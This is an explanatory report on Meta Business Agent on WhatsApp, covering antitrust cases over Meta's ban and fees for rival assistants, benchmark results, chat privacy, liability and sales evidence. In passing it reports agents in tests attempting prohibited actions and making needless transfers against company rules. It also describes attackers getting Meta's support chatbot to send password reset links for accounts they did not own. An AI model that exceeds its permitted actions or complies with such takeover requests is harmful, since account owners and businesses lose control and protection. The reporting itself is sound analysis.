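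Some businesses are hard to classify. A language school, for example, might offer lessons in which students chat with an AI. The school would say it sells lessons, but Meta could decide that the school sells a chatbot, because the terms leave the decision to Meta "in its sole discretion".

### Where assistants can operate, and what they pay

OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT would leave WhatsApp after 15 January, according to 9to5Mac. The ban also blocked tools from Perplexity and Microsoft, PPC Land reports. Meta now admits general-purpose assistants only where the law requires it to. Meta's *New pricing policy for AI Providers leveraging the WhatsApp Business Platform* (2026), updated on 15 October, lists these places by the country code of the user's phone number:

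| Users in | Are assistants allowed? | Meta's fee for AI Providers |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | Yes | Per message from 16 February to 12 May 2026, nothing since |
| The rest of the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) | Yes, since 11 March | Per message from 11 March to 12 May, nothing since |
| Brazil | Yes, since 11 March | Per message since 11 March |
| Türkiye | Yes, since 15 October | Nothing |
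| Other countries | No | Not applicable |

The fee was about five euro cents a message in Italy, according to press reports that Gomes cites. In Brazil it was 6.25 US cents, the price of a marketing message, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Administrative Council for Economic Defense upheld preliminary injunction suspending Meta’s update*. That is about nine times what an ordinary Brazilian business has paid for a service message since October.

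Meta charges for each message, so if an assistant splits its answer into three messages, its maker pays three times. At the Brazilian rate, sending one person ten messages a day costs the maker $18.75 a month, almost the price of a ChatGPT Plus subscription, so few companies could offer a free assistant.

### Italy and the European Commission

Italy's competition authority, the AGCM, acted first. It was already investigating how Meta had built Meta AI into WhatsApp. On 25 November 2025 it extended the investigation to the new terms, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The Italian Competition Authority Imposes Interim Measures*. In December it ordered Meta to suspend the terms during the investigation. Meta exempted Italian phone numbers from the ban, then began charging AI Providers in February.

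The European Commission opened its own case, AT.41034, on 4 December 2025. On 9 February it sent Meta a formal list of allegations, called a statement of objections, according to PPC Land's *EU pushes Meta toward interim measures over WhatsApp AI lockout* (2026). The Commission alleged that Meta was abusing WhatsApp's dominant position among messaging apps to keep out Meta AI's competitors.

Meta changed its policy on 4 March and let assistants back on WhatsApp for a fee. The Commission objected again in April, and on 9 June it ordered Meta to restore free access within five working days. The European Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026) calls the fee "in practice equivalent to the previous access ban". Meta must offer the conditions that applied before 15 October 2025 until the Commission decides the case, or until June 2029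 if that comes first. If Meta doesn't comply, it risks a fine of up to 10% of its annual turnover.

Meta had already stopped charging the fee on 13 May, possibly to avoid an order. Without the order, though, it could have brought the fee back.

Even a dominant company can usually choose whom it does business with. The Commission argues that Meta had developed this interface for other companies and had already let AI companies use it, so shutting them out was different from never admitting them. It also argues that newcomers could lose their chance to challenge the large AI companies while the investigation runs. The Commission had used this kind of emergency order only once before under its current rules, against the chipmaker Broadcom in 2019.

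Meta said in June that it would appeal. The Commission published the full text of its decision in October, and its main investigation has no deadline.

### Brazil and Türkiye

Meta still charges the fee in Brazil despite an order against the company. Luzia and Zapia, two companies whose personal assistants Brazilians mostly use through WhatsApp, complained to CADE on 21 November 2025. CADE's investigators suspended the ban on 12 January 2026, three days before it was due to take full effect, and threatened Meta with a fine of 250,000 reais (about $50,000) a day.

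Meta persuaded a federal court to suspend CADE's order, which allowed Meta to apply the ban. The court reversed itself on 3 March. The next day CADE's tribunal unanimously upheld the order and told Meta to readmit the assistants it had shut out. Meta did so on 11 March, but for a fee.

On 23 April the tribunal ruled that charging broke the order. Meta argued that the order prohibited only exclusion, and that its fee was commercially reasonable and consistent with other platforms. Gomes called the fee a possible "constructive refusal to deal", in which a company excludes its rivals by setting a price they can't afford. CADE kept the daily fine in place until Meta fully complied.

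Six days later, a federal court in São Paulo suspended the fine and ordered the two sides to seek a settlement, according to a Meta filing described in MLex's *Meta says São Paulo court has suspended daily fine over WhatsApp, AI* (2026). The case is under seal. Meta's October update still lists Brazil as a country where AI Providers pay. Even if the fine returned, it would cost Meta only about $18 million a year.

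Türkiye's competition authority tried to rule out a prohibitive fee from the start. On 14 May, its board opened an investigation and ordered Meta to allow general-purpose AI assistants on WhatsApp, on conditions that would not make their work harder "de facto and economically" (Turkish Competition Authority's *It was Decided to Initiate an Investigation and Impose an Interim Measure* (2026)). Meta had one month to comply after receiving the board's written reasons. On 15 October, Meta opened WhatsApp to assistants in Türkiye without a fee. The investigation also covers how Meta built Meta AI into WhatsApp.

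### Meta's defence

Meta told CADE that assistants had put an unexpected load on WhatsApp's systems and caused three outages. It also said the assistants' users kept asking Meta for help it wasn't set up to give. Gomes replied that Meta had listed the outages without technical evidence that assistants caused them. Meta had also let existing assistants stay for three months after announcing the ban, which is hard to reconcile with an urgent danger to the service. Gomes also knew of no reported damage in Italy, where the assistants had remained.

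Meta's argument about money is more convincing. It had made service messages free because it expected businesses to also send marketing messages and other templates, which they pay for. An assistant mostly answers questions, so the company running it could send millions of free messages without ever paying for a template. This justifies some charge, but not necessarily one as high as the price of an advertisement.

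Meta also said that AI companies don't need WhatsApp because they have their own apps and websites. It gave CADE user numbers for those apps, including Luzia's and Zapia's, and offered to let the assistants send WhatsApp users an automatic message for three months, pointing them to other channels.

The main factual dispute is how much AI companies need WhatsApp. Gomes left the user figures to the full investigation, and said CADE could review its order if people turned out to use the assistants mainly through their own apps. But he noted that Brazilian mobile operators often don't count WhatsApp towards a customer's data allowance. Someone with little data left can therefore use an assistant inside WhatsApp for free, but not one in a separate app. In its full decision, the Commission rejected Meta's arguments that access was unnecessary and that technical pressure justified the ban, according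 to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*.

After the June order, Meta complained that the Commission was letting OpenAI and other very large companies use a paid product for free. It called this "regulatory overreach subsidized by the many European companies that pay" (Chan, 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*). Service messages were free for every business at the time, so AI assistants were getting the same terms as other businesses.

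The complaint became stronger on 1 October, when Meta began charging ordinary businesses for service messages. A German shop that has used up its free allowance now pays for each reply from an employee, while OpenAI would pay nothing to have ChatGPT answer the same person. But Meta created this difference itself by introducing the charge nearly four months after the order.

### Do the cases cover Meta's agent for businesses?

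The orders concern assistants that compete with Meta AI. The Commission's order covers "general-purpose AI assistants", and the Turkish one covers those that offer AI "as a primary service". CADE suspended only the clause that excluded AI Providers, and businesses could always hire an AI Provider under that clause.

So in the EU, if a customer in Germany asks ChatGPT about winter boots on WhatsApp, Meta must deliver the answer for free. But if Rosa's had a German branch that used the same OpenAI model to answer its customers, Meta could charge the shop for delivering the answers.

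A competitor of Meta Business Agent could still make a similar complaint about price. Meta owns WhatsApp, sets the delivery fee that its competitors' customers pay, and sells its own agent at a price that includes delivery. In Germany, the delivery fee alone is higher than the price of a typical reply from Meta's agent.

Competition lawyers call this kind of problem a margin squeeze, in which a dominant company charges competitors so much for something they need that they can't match its prices and still make a profit. A common test is whether the dominant company's own product would be profitable if it had to pay the same charge. If Meta's agent had to pay the German rates, it would lose money on a typical reply even before computing costs.

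Meta would have several answers to the claim that it is squeezing competitors' margins. The delivery fee also applies to replies from employees, so Meta didn't aim it only at other AI companies. Some delivery is free, and in Brazil a simple outside AI is still cheaper than Meta's agent, which makes the case for a margin squeeze much weaker there than in Germany. A business can also put another company's agent on its own website, although that doesn't help much if its customers prefer WhatsApp.

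Meta has advantages besides price. It decides which businesses its new WhatsApp search features promote, and it doesn't let its agent share a phone number with a conflicting messaging product. But it excludes banks and some other businesses from using the platform's agent, which leaves those customers to its competitors.

The Commission and CADE have both treated a high fee as a form of exclusion, which would help a competitor that complained about the October charge. But Meta imposed the earlier fee only on AI Providers, the companies it had just tried to ban. The October charge applies to nearly every business on the platform, so a competitor would have to show that it harms competition between agents as well as raising costs for shops.

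The authorities' published statements don't address that question. CADE's two rulings and the Turkish decision came before the London launch. The Commission announced its order six days after the launch, but named only Meta AI as the product that benefited from the ban. The known complaints are also about access for assistants. Luzia and Zapia complained in Brazil, and WABetaInfo's *Europe orders Meta to open WhatsApp to rival AI assistants for free* names the Interaction Company and the French start-up Agentik among the first to object in Europe.

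In its report on the London launch, the trade publication PPC Land noted that Meta was making its own AI the main tool for business conversations while regulators investigated Meta's treatment of competitors. The report came out before Meta had set a price for the agent or announced the new delivery charge. Meta now publishes both prices, so a complaint about the agent today would have much more evidence to cite.

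## What can go wrong when the agent speaks for a business?

Customers will treat an AI agent's replies as statements from the shop, whichever company made the agent. In tests, current agents get many customer service cases wrong, and a shop will probably be held responsible for a false promise its agent makes. A shop that uses Meta's agent also lets Meta read its customers' messages.

### Wrong answers and broken rules

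Nobody appears to have published an independent test of Meta Business Agent. Meta doesn't name the model behind it, so a shop can't look up that model's results either. The best evidence comes from tests of other agents. In these tests, a language model usually plays the customer, and the agent has to solve the customer's problem with software tools while following a company's rules.

*CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao at Salesforce, 2026) tested 16 AI systems on 555 tasks from nine areas of business. An agent passed a task only if it met every condition, such as taking the right actions, giving the customer the right information and leaving other records alone. *PersonaChatBench* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 132 customer service cases, among other tasks, and repeated each case with customers who behaved differently.

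The banking test in *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) uses an invented bank with 698 documents about its products and rules. An average task required about 19 of those documents and nine or ten tool calls. Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* gives more recent scores on the test.

| Test | Highest score | Best model | Best score by a Meta model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banerjee and colleagues, 125 customer support tasks | 68% | Muse Glimmer 30B | 68% (Muse Glimmer 30B) |
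| Deng and colleagues, customer service cases | 94 out of 100 | Gemini 3.8 | 36 out of 100 (Muse Glimmer 30B) |
| Shi and colleagues, banking, March 2026 | 25.5% | GPT-5.2 | None reported |
| Artificial Analysis, banking, more recent | 51.3% | Qwen3.8 Max | 50.5% (Muse Spark 1.3) |

Muse Glimmer, a small Meta model, came first on the Salesforce support tasks and second to last on the customer service cases. So even if Meta named the agent's model, Rosa could learn little from a single test score about how it would treat her customers. These percentages also don't predict how often a shoe shop's agent would fail. Most of Rosa's customers ask about sizes and parcels, and those questions are easier to answer than ones about a bank's rules on lost cards.

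Knowing the kinds of mistakes an agent makes is more useful to a shop than knowing its scores. In one Salesforce run, the agent put a $15.50 purchase through twice. Its reply to the customer was fine, and the mistake showed only in the customer's loyalty points, which were 310 instead of 155. In about a tenth of the runs that had a reply to grade, the agent told the customer the right thing but failed the task. An owner who tests an agent only by reading its replies would miss these failures, so Rosa should also check the orders it creates.

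One successful test doesn't show that an agent will succeed every time. Gemini 3.8 Flash, the best system overall in the Salesforce test, averaged 85.5% over three rounds but solved only 78.2% of the tasks in all three. On the banking test in March, the best score fell from 25.5% to 13.4% when a model had to succeed at a task in all four attempts.

An agent's success also depends on how the customer behaves. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 95% of conversations with customers who doubted themselves, but in only 72% with customers who asked for reasons. Deng and colleagues found that requests for reasons could lead models to pass the case to a person unnecessarily, and that some customers left before the agent had finished the job. In one case, 17 of the 20 models correctly restored a customer's service but then transferred the customer to a manager, although the rules said to close the case.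 If a small shop's agent makes a needless transfer late in the evening, the customer has to wait until morning.

Even when Shi and colleagues gave the models the documents they needed, the best one solved only 40% of the banking tasks. In one task, a customer who has lost a wallet asks the agent to freeze a bank card, but the rules for that card and its recent transactions mean the agent has to cancel it. Banks can't use Meta's agent, but a large retailer with different return rules for sale items, faulty goods and marketplace sellers has a milder version of the same problem.

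Vendors may prefer to quote τ-bench, an older family of customer service tests with higher scores. LLM Reference's *tau-bench* lists a top result of 95.3%, on a version about telephone support. But according to Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, original)*, 24 of the 50 tasks in the original airline test have known faults, including wrong answer keys. *J-tau* (2026), which presents a Japanese version of the test, reports that τ-bench's method of combining scores makes some models look better than they are. The original is in English, and an earlier extension to five other languages relied mainly on machine translation. That is a serious gap for judging Meta's agent, which Meta first tested in countries such as Mexico, Brazil and India.

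A business can reduce the risk by putting its rules into software instead of only describing them to the model. *Beyond IVR* (Balaji, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents followed a company's policy much more closely when the surrounding program controlled the steps. With that help, the small model GPT-4o-mini did better than the larger GPT-4o. Both models are old now, but the advice still makes sense. If Rosa's accepts returns for 14 days, its order software should reject a return on day 15, whatever the agent has told the customer.

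In the app, the owner's main protection is to read replies before customers do, either in test mode or as drafts. Both take time, and with drafts, customers lose the instant answers that make the agent attractive. She could use drafts for the first few weeks, then let the agent answer alone on the topics it handles well.

### When the agent has permission to act

An agent can also carry out a request from someone who has no right to make it. Days before the London event, attackers used Meta's support chatbot to take over Instagram accounts, some of them well known. The chatbot helps users who have lost access to their accounts and is a separate product from Meta Business Agent.

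The attackers asked the chatbot to connect someone else's account to an email address they controlled, according to The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts*. Because of a bug, Meta's system failed to check that the address belonged to the account, so the chatbot sent the attackers the password reset link. Accounts without two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, had no further protection.

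GB News' *'Massive exploit' of Meta AI chatbot* (2026) puts the number of affected accounts at more than 20,000, while Android Authority's *Hackers used Meta AI to expose over 34,000 Instagram accounts* (2026) puts it at 34,000. The higher figure may include accounts that had data exposed but weren't taken over. A Meta spokesperson said on 1 June that the company had resolved the issue, but The Next Web reported that attackers were still hijacking accounts a day later. GB News reported that Meta withdrew the support chatbot, while Android Authority reported that it paused only the recovery tool.

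Asked about the thefts in London, Naomi Gleit said, "It wasn't the agent." She told Reuters that a separate technical check had a bug, which people discovered because they were using the agent.

Gleit is right about where the bug was. An ordinary web form connected to the same broken check would have sent out the same links, and a better language model wouldn't have repaired the check. But this is a poor defence of the product as a whole. Customers use a model connected to tools, and Meta let this one reset passwords without making sure that the check worked. A human support worker might also have become suspicious after reset requests for ten famous accounts in an hour.

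The same weakness could appear in a shop's own connectors. Suppose Rosa's order software returns the customer's name, address and purchases to anyone who enters an order number. Employees have used it for years without trouble because they ask the customer a few questions first. Once the agent can call that software, a stranger who guesses order numbers might get Ana's address. It would be safer for the software to compare the phone number on the order with the WhatsApp number the message came from, which the platform can supply, and refuse if they don't match.

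Agents sometimes attempt prohibited actions, which is a good reason to have software block them. In 165 of the Salesforce tasks, the rules prohibited certain actions, changes to certain records or the use of another person's details. The agents broke at least one of these prohibitions in about 9% of runs, including attempts that the software blocked.

A shop can limit these risks by first giving the agent only tools that look things up, then letting it handle orders. Employees can keep handling refunds and address changes until the shop has tested the checks on each.

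### Who can read the chat?

Meta's help page for customers, *About business chats using AI from Meta*, says that the customer, the business and Meta can all see these chats, and that Meta may use service providers to support them (Meta, 2025). The page was last updated in July 2025, when the agent was still called Business AI.

With end-to-end encryption, only the people in a chat can read it, not the company that carries the messages. WhatsApp is known for this, but whether it applies to a chat with a business depends on how the business answers. The table draws on Meta's help page, WhatsApp's current answers on privacy, and Facebook's *Making It Easier to Manage Business Conversations on WhatsApp* (2020), which set out the rule for the app.

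| Who answers Ana on WhatsApp | Who can read the chat | End-to-end encrypted? |
|---|---|---|
| A friend | Ana and the friend | Yes |
| Rosa, typing in the WhatsApp Business app | Ana and the shop | Yes |
| An employee of a business that stores its chats with Meta | Ana, the business and Meta as its host | Not by WhatsApp's own definition |
| Meta Business Agent | Ana, the business and Meta | No |

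The agent therefore affects encryption most for small shops. A large business that stores its chats with Meta has already given up end-to-end encryption, but Rosa still has it and loses it for every customer the agent answers.

Rosa's old chats raise another problem if she lets the agent learn from them. Ana may have written her messages last year, when only she and Rosa could read them, but Meta presumably has to process them for this. Ana has no say in that decision. A shop whose customers write about sensitive matters should probably keep its old chats from the agent.

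WhatsApp also tells customers that every message uses the same encryption until it reaches the intended recipient. This is true but easy to misread, because when a business uses the agent, the recipient includes Meta's computers. The same page says that message content "is not shared with Meta", which can only be true of chats that don't use Meta's AI or hosting.

A chat doesn't necessarily become private again when the customer asks for a person. In the app, the agent keeps learning after the owner takes over, so Meta's systems must still be processing what Ana and Rosa write. On the platform, the agent stops replying after a handoff but may keep observing the chat. Ana should assume that Meta can read the whole chat, including the part with the employee.

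Meta may use customers' messages and feedback to improve its AI, according to its help page. Its terms restrict training by outside AI companies, so Meta can use data that it largely denies to competitors.

It is less clear whether Meta uses chats with the agent to target ads. *Data Privacy & Security*, part of Meta's documentation for the WhatsApp Business Platform, describes Meta as a service provider that processes messages on the business's instructions, and says Meta won't "automatically" use them to decide which ads a person sees. But that describes the platform in general, not the agent specifically. Since December 2025, Meta has used people's conversations with its AI to personalise ads in most regions, leaving out sensitive topics. Its help page places chats with a business's AI under the same AI terms and privacy policy as its other AI.

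WhatsApp warns that a business can use what customers tell it for its own marketing, including ads on Meta's apps. If Ana asks a shop about wide boots and then sees ads for them on Instagram, the shop may have caused this by using the chat, even if Meta never used it for advertising.

Messenger and Instagram offer less protection. Social Media Today reported that business chats on Messenger are shared with Meta, which could use them to target ads later, and that Meta added a "Business Chat" label to distinguish them more clearly from personal chats. Meta removed end-to-end encrypted chats from Instagram on 8 May 2026, according to Malwarebytes' *Meta’s confusing new approach to chat privacy* (2026).

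The same article describes Incognito Chat, a mode of the Meta AI assistant on WhatsApp in which, according to Meta, no one else can read a user's conversations with the AI, including Meta. If that works as promised, Meta's access to customers' chats with a shop's agent is partly a choice, because the business needs to see those chats but Meta doesn't obviously need to.

WhatsApp shows customers a blue notice in the chat when a business uses Meta's services. Ana can type "/download-ai-info" to get a copy of the conversation and "/reset-ai" to delete the conversation for herself, the business and Meta. If the agent has promised her something, she should download the chat before she deletes it.

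Meta's ban on health and finance businesses keeps some of the most sensitive chats away from the agent, and its automatic check rejects skills that ask for information such as identity numbers. But customers can still volunteer private information. For example, someone who needs shoes after foot surgery may well tell a shoe shop about the surgery.

### Who answers for a false promise?

An early case is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia decided in February 2024. After a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement discounts. The chatbot said Moffatt could buy a ticket and claim the discount within 90 days. It also linked to a page with the airline's actual policy, which didn't allow claims after the trip, and Air Canada refused to pay.

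Air Canada argued that Moffatt should have read the linked page and, in the tribunal's account, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected both arguments. It said that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, that the airline was responsible for everything on that website, and that a customer had no reason to trust one part of it less than another. The tribunal also found that Air Canada had been careless about the chatbot's accuracy and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the answer. The airline had to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

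The reasoning in the decision fits Meta's agent well, although the decision doesn't bind other courts and Air Canada's chatbot was much simpler than today's agents. Meta's agent could tell Ana that she has 60 days to return her boots. She would read this in a chat under Rosa's name, from an agent that Meta advertises as replying "just like you". If anything, Ana has more reason to rely on the agent than Moffatt had to rely on the chatbot, because the agent can also take her order.

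Two later rulings favoured the AI's maker, but for reasons that don't help a shop much. In May 2025, a court in Georgia dismissed the radio host Mark Walters's defamation claim against OpenAI over a false answer from ChatGPT, partly because OpenAI had warned users that answers could be wrong. In a case reported in January 2026, the Hangzhou Internet Court in China rejected a claim from a man whose AI assistant gave him wrong information about a university and promised compensation for any mistake. The court held that an AI can't make a binding promise of its own, and that this promise didn't express the company's intention.

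Both cases concerned general assistants talking about other people's affairs. Rosa's shop chose to have its agent speak for it, and the agent talks about the shop's own prices and return rules, which the shop knows and can correct. A court could accept the Hangzhou reasoning that software has no intentions and still find that the shop had carelessly misled a customer.

Customers can't hold a shop to everything its agent says. In December 2023, a man got a California car dealer's chatbot to agree to sell him a new Chevrolet for one dollar. The dealer didn't honour the offer, and a court probably wouldn't force it to, because nobody could reasonably believe the offer was genuine. The harder cases are plausible mistakes, such as an agent offering a 20% discount that ended last week.

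Under a 2024 Utah law, a business accused of breaking the state's consumer protection rules can't defend itself by saying that generative AI made the statement at issue.

A shop shouldn't count on Meta to cover the loss. Meta warns customers that the AI's answers may be inaccurate, and describes all of its guidance as "suggestions" that don't guarantee any outcome. That warning protects Meta more than it protects Rosa's, since a shop can hardly tell customers that its own return policy isn't binding. According to 360dialog's *Enable your agent*, a business on the platform must accept the Meta Business AI Terms of Service once for each WhatsApp account before it can use the agent. WhatsApp's general policy for businesses also makes them responsible for giving customers the necessary privacy notices and, if they automate replies, a clear way to reach a person.

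Even a business that wanted to claim against Meta would have to work out which company to pursue. Under the Meta (2025) terms for WhatsApp Business, businesses in the United States, Canada and Brazil contract with Meta Platforms, Inc., and those everywhere else contract with Meta Platforms Ireland Limited. For a dispute over one pair of boots, it will be cheaper for Rosa to honour the promise and correct the agent. A large retailer whose agent gives the same wrong discount to 5,000 people has a more serious problem and should keep its own copies of the chats.

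### Telling customers that they are talking to AI

Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required AI systems that talk directly to people to disclose that they are AI, unless this is obvious. They must do so no later than the first interaction. The Act has much stricter rules for high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, but a shop's customer service agent wouldn't normally count as high-risk.

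This duty falls on the provider, the company that develops the system and offers it under its own name. For Meta Business Agent that is most likely Meta, which says it labels the replies "generated by AI". A shop that builds its own agent on another company's model may be the provider and have to add the notice. The fine for a breach can be up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small businesses, the limit is the lower of the two.

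The label matters more because Meta designs the agent to imitate the owner's way of writing. Without the label, a regular customer who has chatted with Rosa for years might not notice that an AI is now replying. When the AI only drafts a reply and Rosa sends it, the customer is arguably talking to Rosa, so the EU rule probably doesn't apply.

The United States has no general federal rule like this, but several states have their own. California prohibits misleading people about a bot's artificial identity in order to sell them something. Maine requires a notice if a reasonable customer might otherwise mistake a chatbot for a person. Meta's label should satisfy most such rules, provided the shop doesn't undermine it. Rosa could undermine it by writing a skill that calls the agent "Sofia" and tells it to talk about its weekend. She would gain little, and if Sofia then promised a refund that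 the shop refused to pay, the pretence would make Rosa's position worse.

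## Do the agents raise sales, and do they earn Meta money?

In a large experiment in online retail, an AI that answered shoppers' questions raised sales, but Meta doesn't appear to have published a similar test of its own agent. It also hasn't disclosed how much the agent earns. Even a million paying subscribers would bring in very little compared with Meta's income from ads or its spending on AI.

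### How many businesses use the agent?

Meta's figures count different things, and the largest of them isn't about the agent at all:

| Figure | Date | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million a week | Start of 2026 | Conversations with Business AI, the earlier version |
| More than 10 million a week | April 2026 | The same |
| More than 1 million | June 2026 | Businesses using the agent or an earlier chatbot version |
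| More than 1 million a week | July 2026 | Businesses using the agent |
| More than 1 billion a day | May 2025 | All conversations with businesses, whoever or whatever replies |

PYMNTS's *Meta’s AI Is Delivering but Comes With a Hefty Price Tag* also reports the tenfold rise in conversations, which came while Meta was opening Business AI to more countries. Some of the growth therefore came from shops that couldn't use it in January, so the rise doesn't show that shops in Mexico, which already had it, were using it more.

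In Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), held on 29 July, Zuckerberg said more than 1 million businesses were using agents every week "to talk to their customers or complete sales". This was the same round number as in June, although the agents had been free worldwide for the eight weeks in between. The true number may have grown a lot since June, but Meta's figures don't show whether it did. They also don't separate businesses whose agents completed sales from those whose agents only gave out information, such as opening hours.

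Ten million conversations a week across a million businesses would be about ten each. The average is rough because the two figures come from different months, but it suggests that many of the businesses are very small or let the agent answer only some of their chats. A shop that automates ten chats a week doesn't save much labour.

More than 200 million small businesses use WhatsApp, according to Quartz, so a million would be about one in 200. Meta's AI tools for making ads are more widely used. By July, over 9 million small businesses were using at least one of them.

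Meta's *Beyond chatbots* attributes the figure of a billion daily conversations to internal data, but elsewhere describes it as a billion messages. The difference is large, since one conversation can contain twenty messages. If the figure counts conversations, the agent's 10 million conversations a week were about one in 700 of the weekly total.

On the October earnings call, Zuckerberg said that Muse, Meta's personal agent for consumers, had gained over 10 million accounts in the US and Canada within six weeks of its launch, as Estrada (2026) writes in *Meta's CFO Susan Li has a new AI customer in mind*. Those accounts shouldn't be added to the million businesses. Neither Estrada nor Veiga (2026), in *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates*, reports a new figure for Meta Business Agent.

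### What Meta's customers report

Meta's evidence that the agent helps businesses consists of testimonials and results from companies it chose to feature:

| Company | Reported result | What the result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Movida, car rental, Brazil | 44% more daily bookings through WhatsApp than a year earlier | How many customers would have booked another way |
| Movida | A conversion rate of 14.9% in week four of a test, against a previous best of 9.7% | What happened in the other weeks |
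| Sem Parar, toll payments, Latin America | 70% of drivers who started a payment in the chat completed it | How many completed it before |
| Trendyol, online retail | Product recommendations in 13% of conversations, and a median response time under seven seconds | Whether customers bought more |

Movida, a car rental company with nearly 400 locations, has an agent that handles the whole booking, from choosing a car to paying for it. Li told investors that returning customers could complete a reservation in as few as three messages.

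But the 44% increase compares one month with the same month a year earlier. Movida may have had more customers overall by then, or advertised its WhatsApp number more. Some people who booked in the chat might otherwise have booked on the website, so their bookings would not be extra rentals. The conversion rate is a better measure because it doesn't rise simply when more people message the company. Still, Meta reports it for a single week, when prices may have been better or more customers may have already decided to rent.

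Movida also reports that the agent resolved 85% of conversations without human help. Meta doesn't explain what counts as resolved. If conversations that customers abandon count, as they do for Intercom's agent, the figure overstates how many people got what they wanted.

Sem Parar's 70% covers only drivers who had already started to pay. Across all sessions, 13% of queries led to a payment, which is a better guide to what a business can expect. Meta lists Sem Parar under financial services, which its July rules exclude from the platform, so Meta may make exceptions for selected partners.

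Meta says in a footnote that these results are "self-reported and not identifiably repeatable". They also come from large companies that connected their own systems to the agent. Movida's chief executive, Gustavo Moscatelli, credits the agent's links to the company's reservation, pricing, payment and biometric systems. A shop that turns on the agent in the WhatsApp Business app gets none of these links.

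A typical company may also gain less than the three successful ones Meta chose as examples. In the same report, Meta cites research by Forrester, a market research firm, which found that 75% of enterprise leaders have adopted agentic AI but only 15% are seeing returns. Meta blames poor connections between the AI and a company's work, which is plausible.

### What controlled studies found

A controlled experiment avoids these problems by giving the AI to some customers at random and comparing their purchases with everyone else's. Last year's sales and the time of year then affect both groups equally.

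*Generative AI and Firm Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) describes the closest experiment to Meta's agent. In trials involving millions of users and products in 2023 and 2024, a large cross-border online retailer added generative AI to seven parts of its service. The largest gain, 16.3% in sales, came from a chatbot that answered shoppers' questions before they bought. Some of the other uses had no measurable effect.

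Sales rose mainly because a larger share of shoppers bought something. The size of the gain depended on what the AI replaced. Rosa's could gain a lot from an agent if evening questions now go unanswered until morning. If Rosa already replies within a minute, the shop has less to gain, and could lose sales if the agent's answers are worse than hers.

The retailer also had far more data and engineers than a shoe shop, but its experiments used older models, and today's models should answer better. The 16.3% figure is therefore good evidence that AI chat can raise sales, but a poor guide to how much any particular shop on WhatsApp would gain.

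*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 customer support workers at a software company. An AI suggested replies, and the workers decided whether to use them. Workers with the AI resolved 15% more problems per hour on average. The company introduced the tool gradually, so the study could compare workers who got it early with those who got it later, but it was not a true experiment because the rollout was not random.

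New and less skilled workers gained the most from the suggestions, while the most experienced workers gained little speed and the quality of their work fell slightly. The "Suggestions" mode in the WhatsApp Business app works in a similar way, so it would probably help a new employee at Rosa's more than Rosa, who knows every boot in the shop. The study doesn't show what happens when the AI replies alone.

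The label that tells customers they are talking to AI may reduce sales. Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019), in *Machines vs. Humans*, randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers of a financial company to sales calls from a chatbot or a person. The chatbot sold as well as proficient workers when customers didn't know it was a chatbot, but telling them at the start of the call cut purchases by about 80%.

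The effect on Ana would probably be much smaller, because she writes to the shop wanting boots, whereas those customers received a sales call. People have also become far more used to AI since 2019. The result is still a reason to measure sales with the label in place, since Meta's agent carries one and EU law requires it.

### Could a small shop tell whether it works?

Suppose Rosa's sells 40 pairs of boots a month through chat at $50 a pair and keeps $15 of each sale after costs. One extra pair a month would pay for the cheapest Meta One plan, which costs $14.99. If the full 16.3% gain carried over, the shop would sell six or seven more pairs a month and earn almost $100 more.

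Rosa couldn't easily see such a gain, because she makes about 40 sales a month and that total can easily rise or fall by six from one month to the next by chance. She could turn the agent on every other week and compare the orders, but she would need roughly 1,300 sales, or almost three years, to distinguish a 16% gain from luck with reasonable confidence.

Rosa would do better to look at specific chats. If Ana writes at 11 p.m., gets an answer from the agent and orders that night, the agent may well have made the sale. If Ana leaves after a wrong answer, the agent may have lost a sale. Rosa can't work out a percentage from a few dozen such chats, but she can use them to judge whether the agent is worth $15.

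Large companies such as Movida and Trendyol have no such excuse. They could send a random half of their customers to the agent and the rest to the old service, and would know within weeks how many extra bookings or orders the agent brought. Meta could run the same test across thousands of small shops, which would give owners much better evidence than another success story.

### What Meta earns from messages and subscriptions

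Meta's revenue from paid WhatsApp messages passed an annual rate of $2 billion in December 2025. The agent was still free for most businesses then.

Meta includes this income in "other revenue" from its apps, along with subscriptions. The agent's income presumably goes there too, but Meta doesn't report it separately. The table combines figures from Meta's July call, PPC Land's *meta reports 26 revenue growth amid infrastructure spending surge*, Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026), and Belcourt's *META* (2026), an AI-written analysis of Meta's results.

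| Quarter | Ad revenue | Other revenue from the apps |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2025 | $50.1 billion | $0.69 billion |
| October–December 2025 | $58.1 billion | About $0.8 billion |
| January–March 2026 | $55.0 billion | About $0.9 billion |
| April–June 2026 | $59.4 billion | $1.0 billion |
| July–September 2026 | $63.1 billion | Probably about $1.1 billion |

The last figure is an estimate. Meta earned $1.54 billion from everything except ads that quarter, including glasses and headsets. Those devices brought in $431 million the quarter before. If they brought in about the same again, Meta earned about $1.1 billion from everything else. Strong sales of its new glasses would lower that figure.

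Other revenue grew 73% in the year to the second quarter of 2026. Li credited paid messaging and subscriptions, and the agent can't have contributed much because Meta hadn't started charging for it by the token. In the third quarter, Meta charged by the token for two months and offered the full range of Meta One plans for about two weeks. If the estimate is right, other revenue rose by about $100 million that quarter, similar to the increases in earlier quarters, so there is no sign of a jump from the agent.

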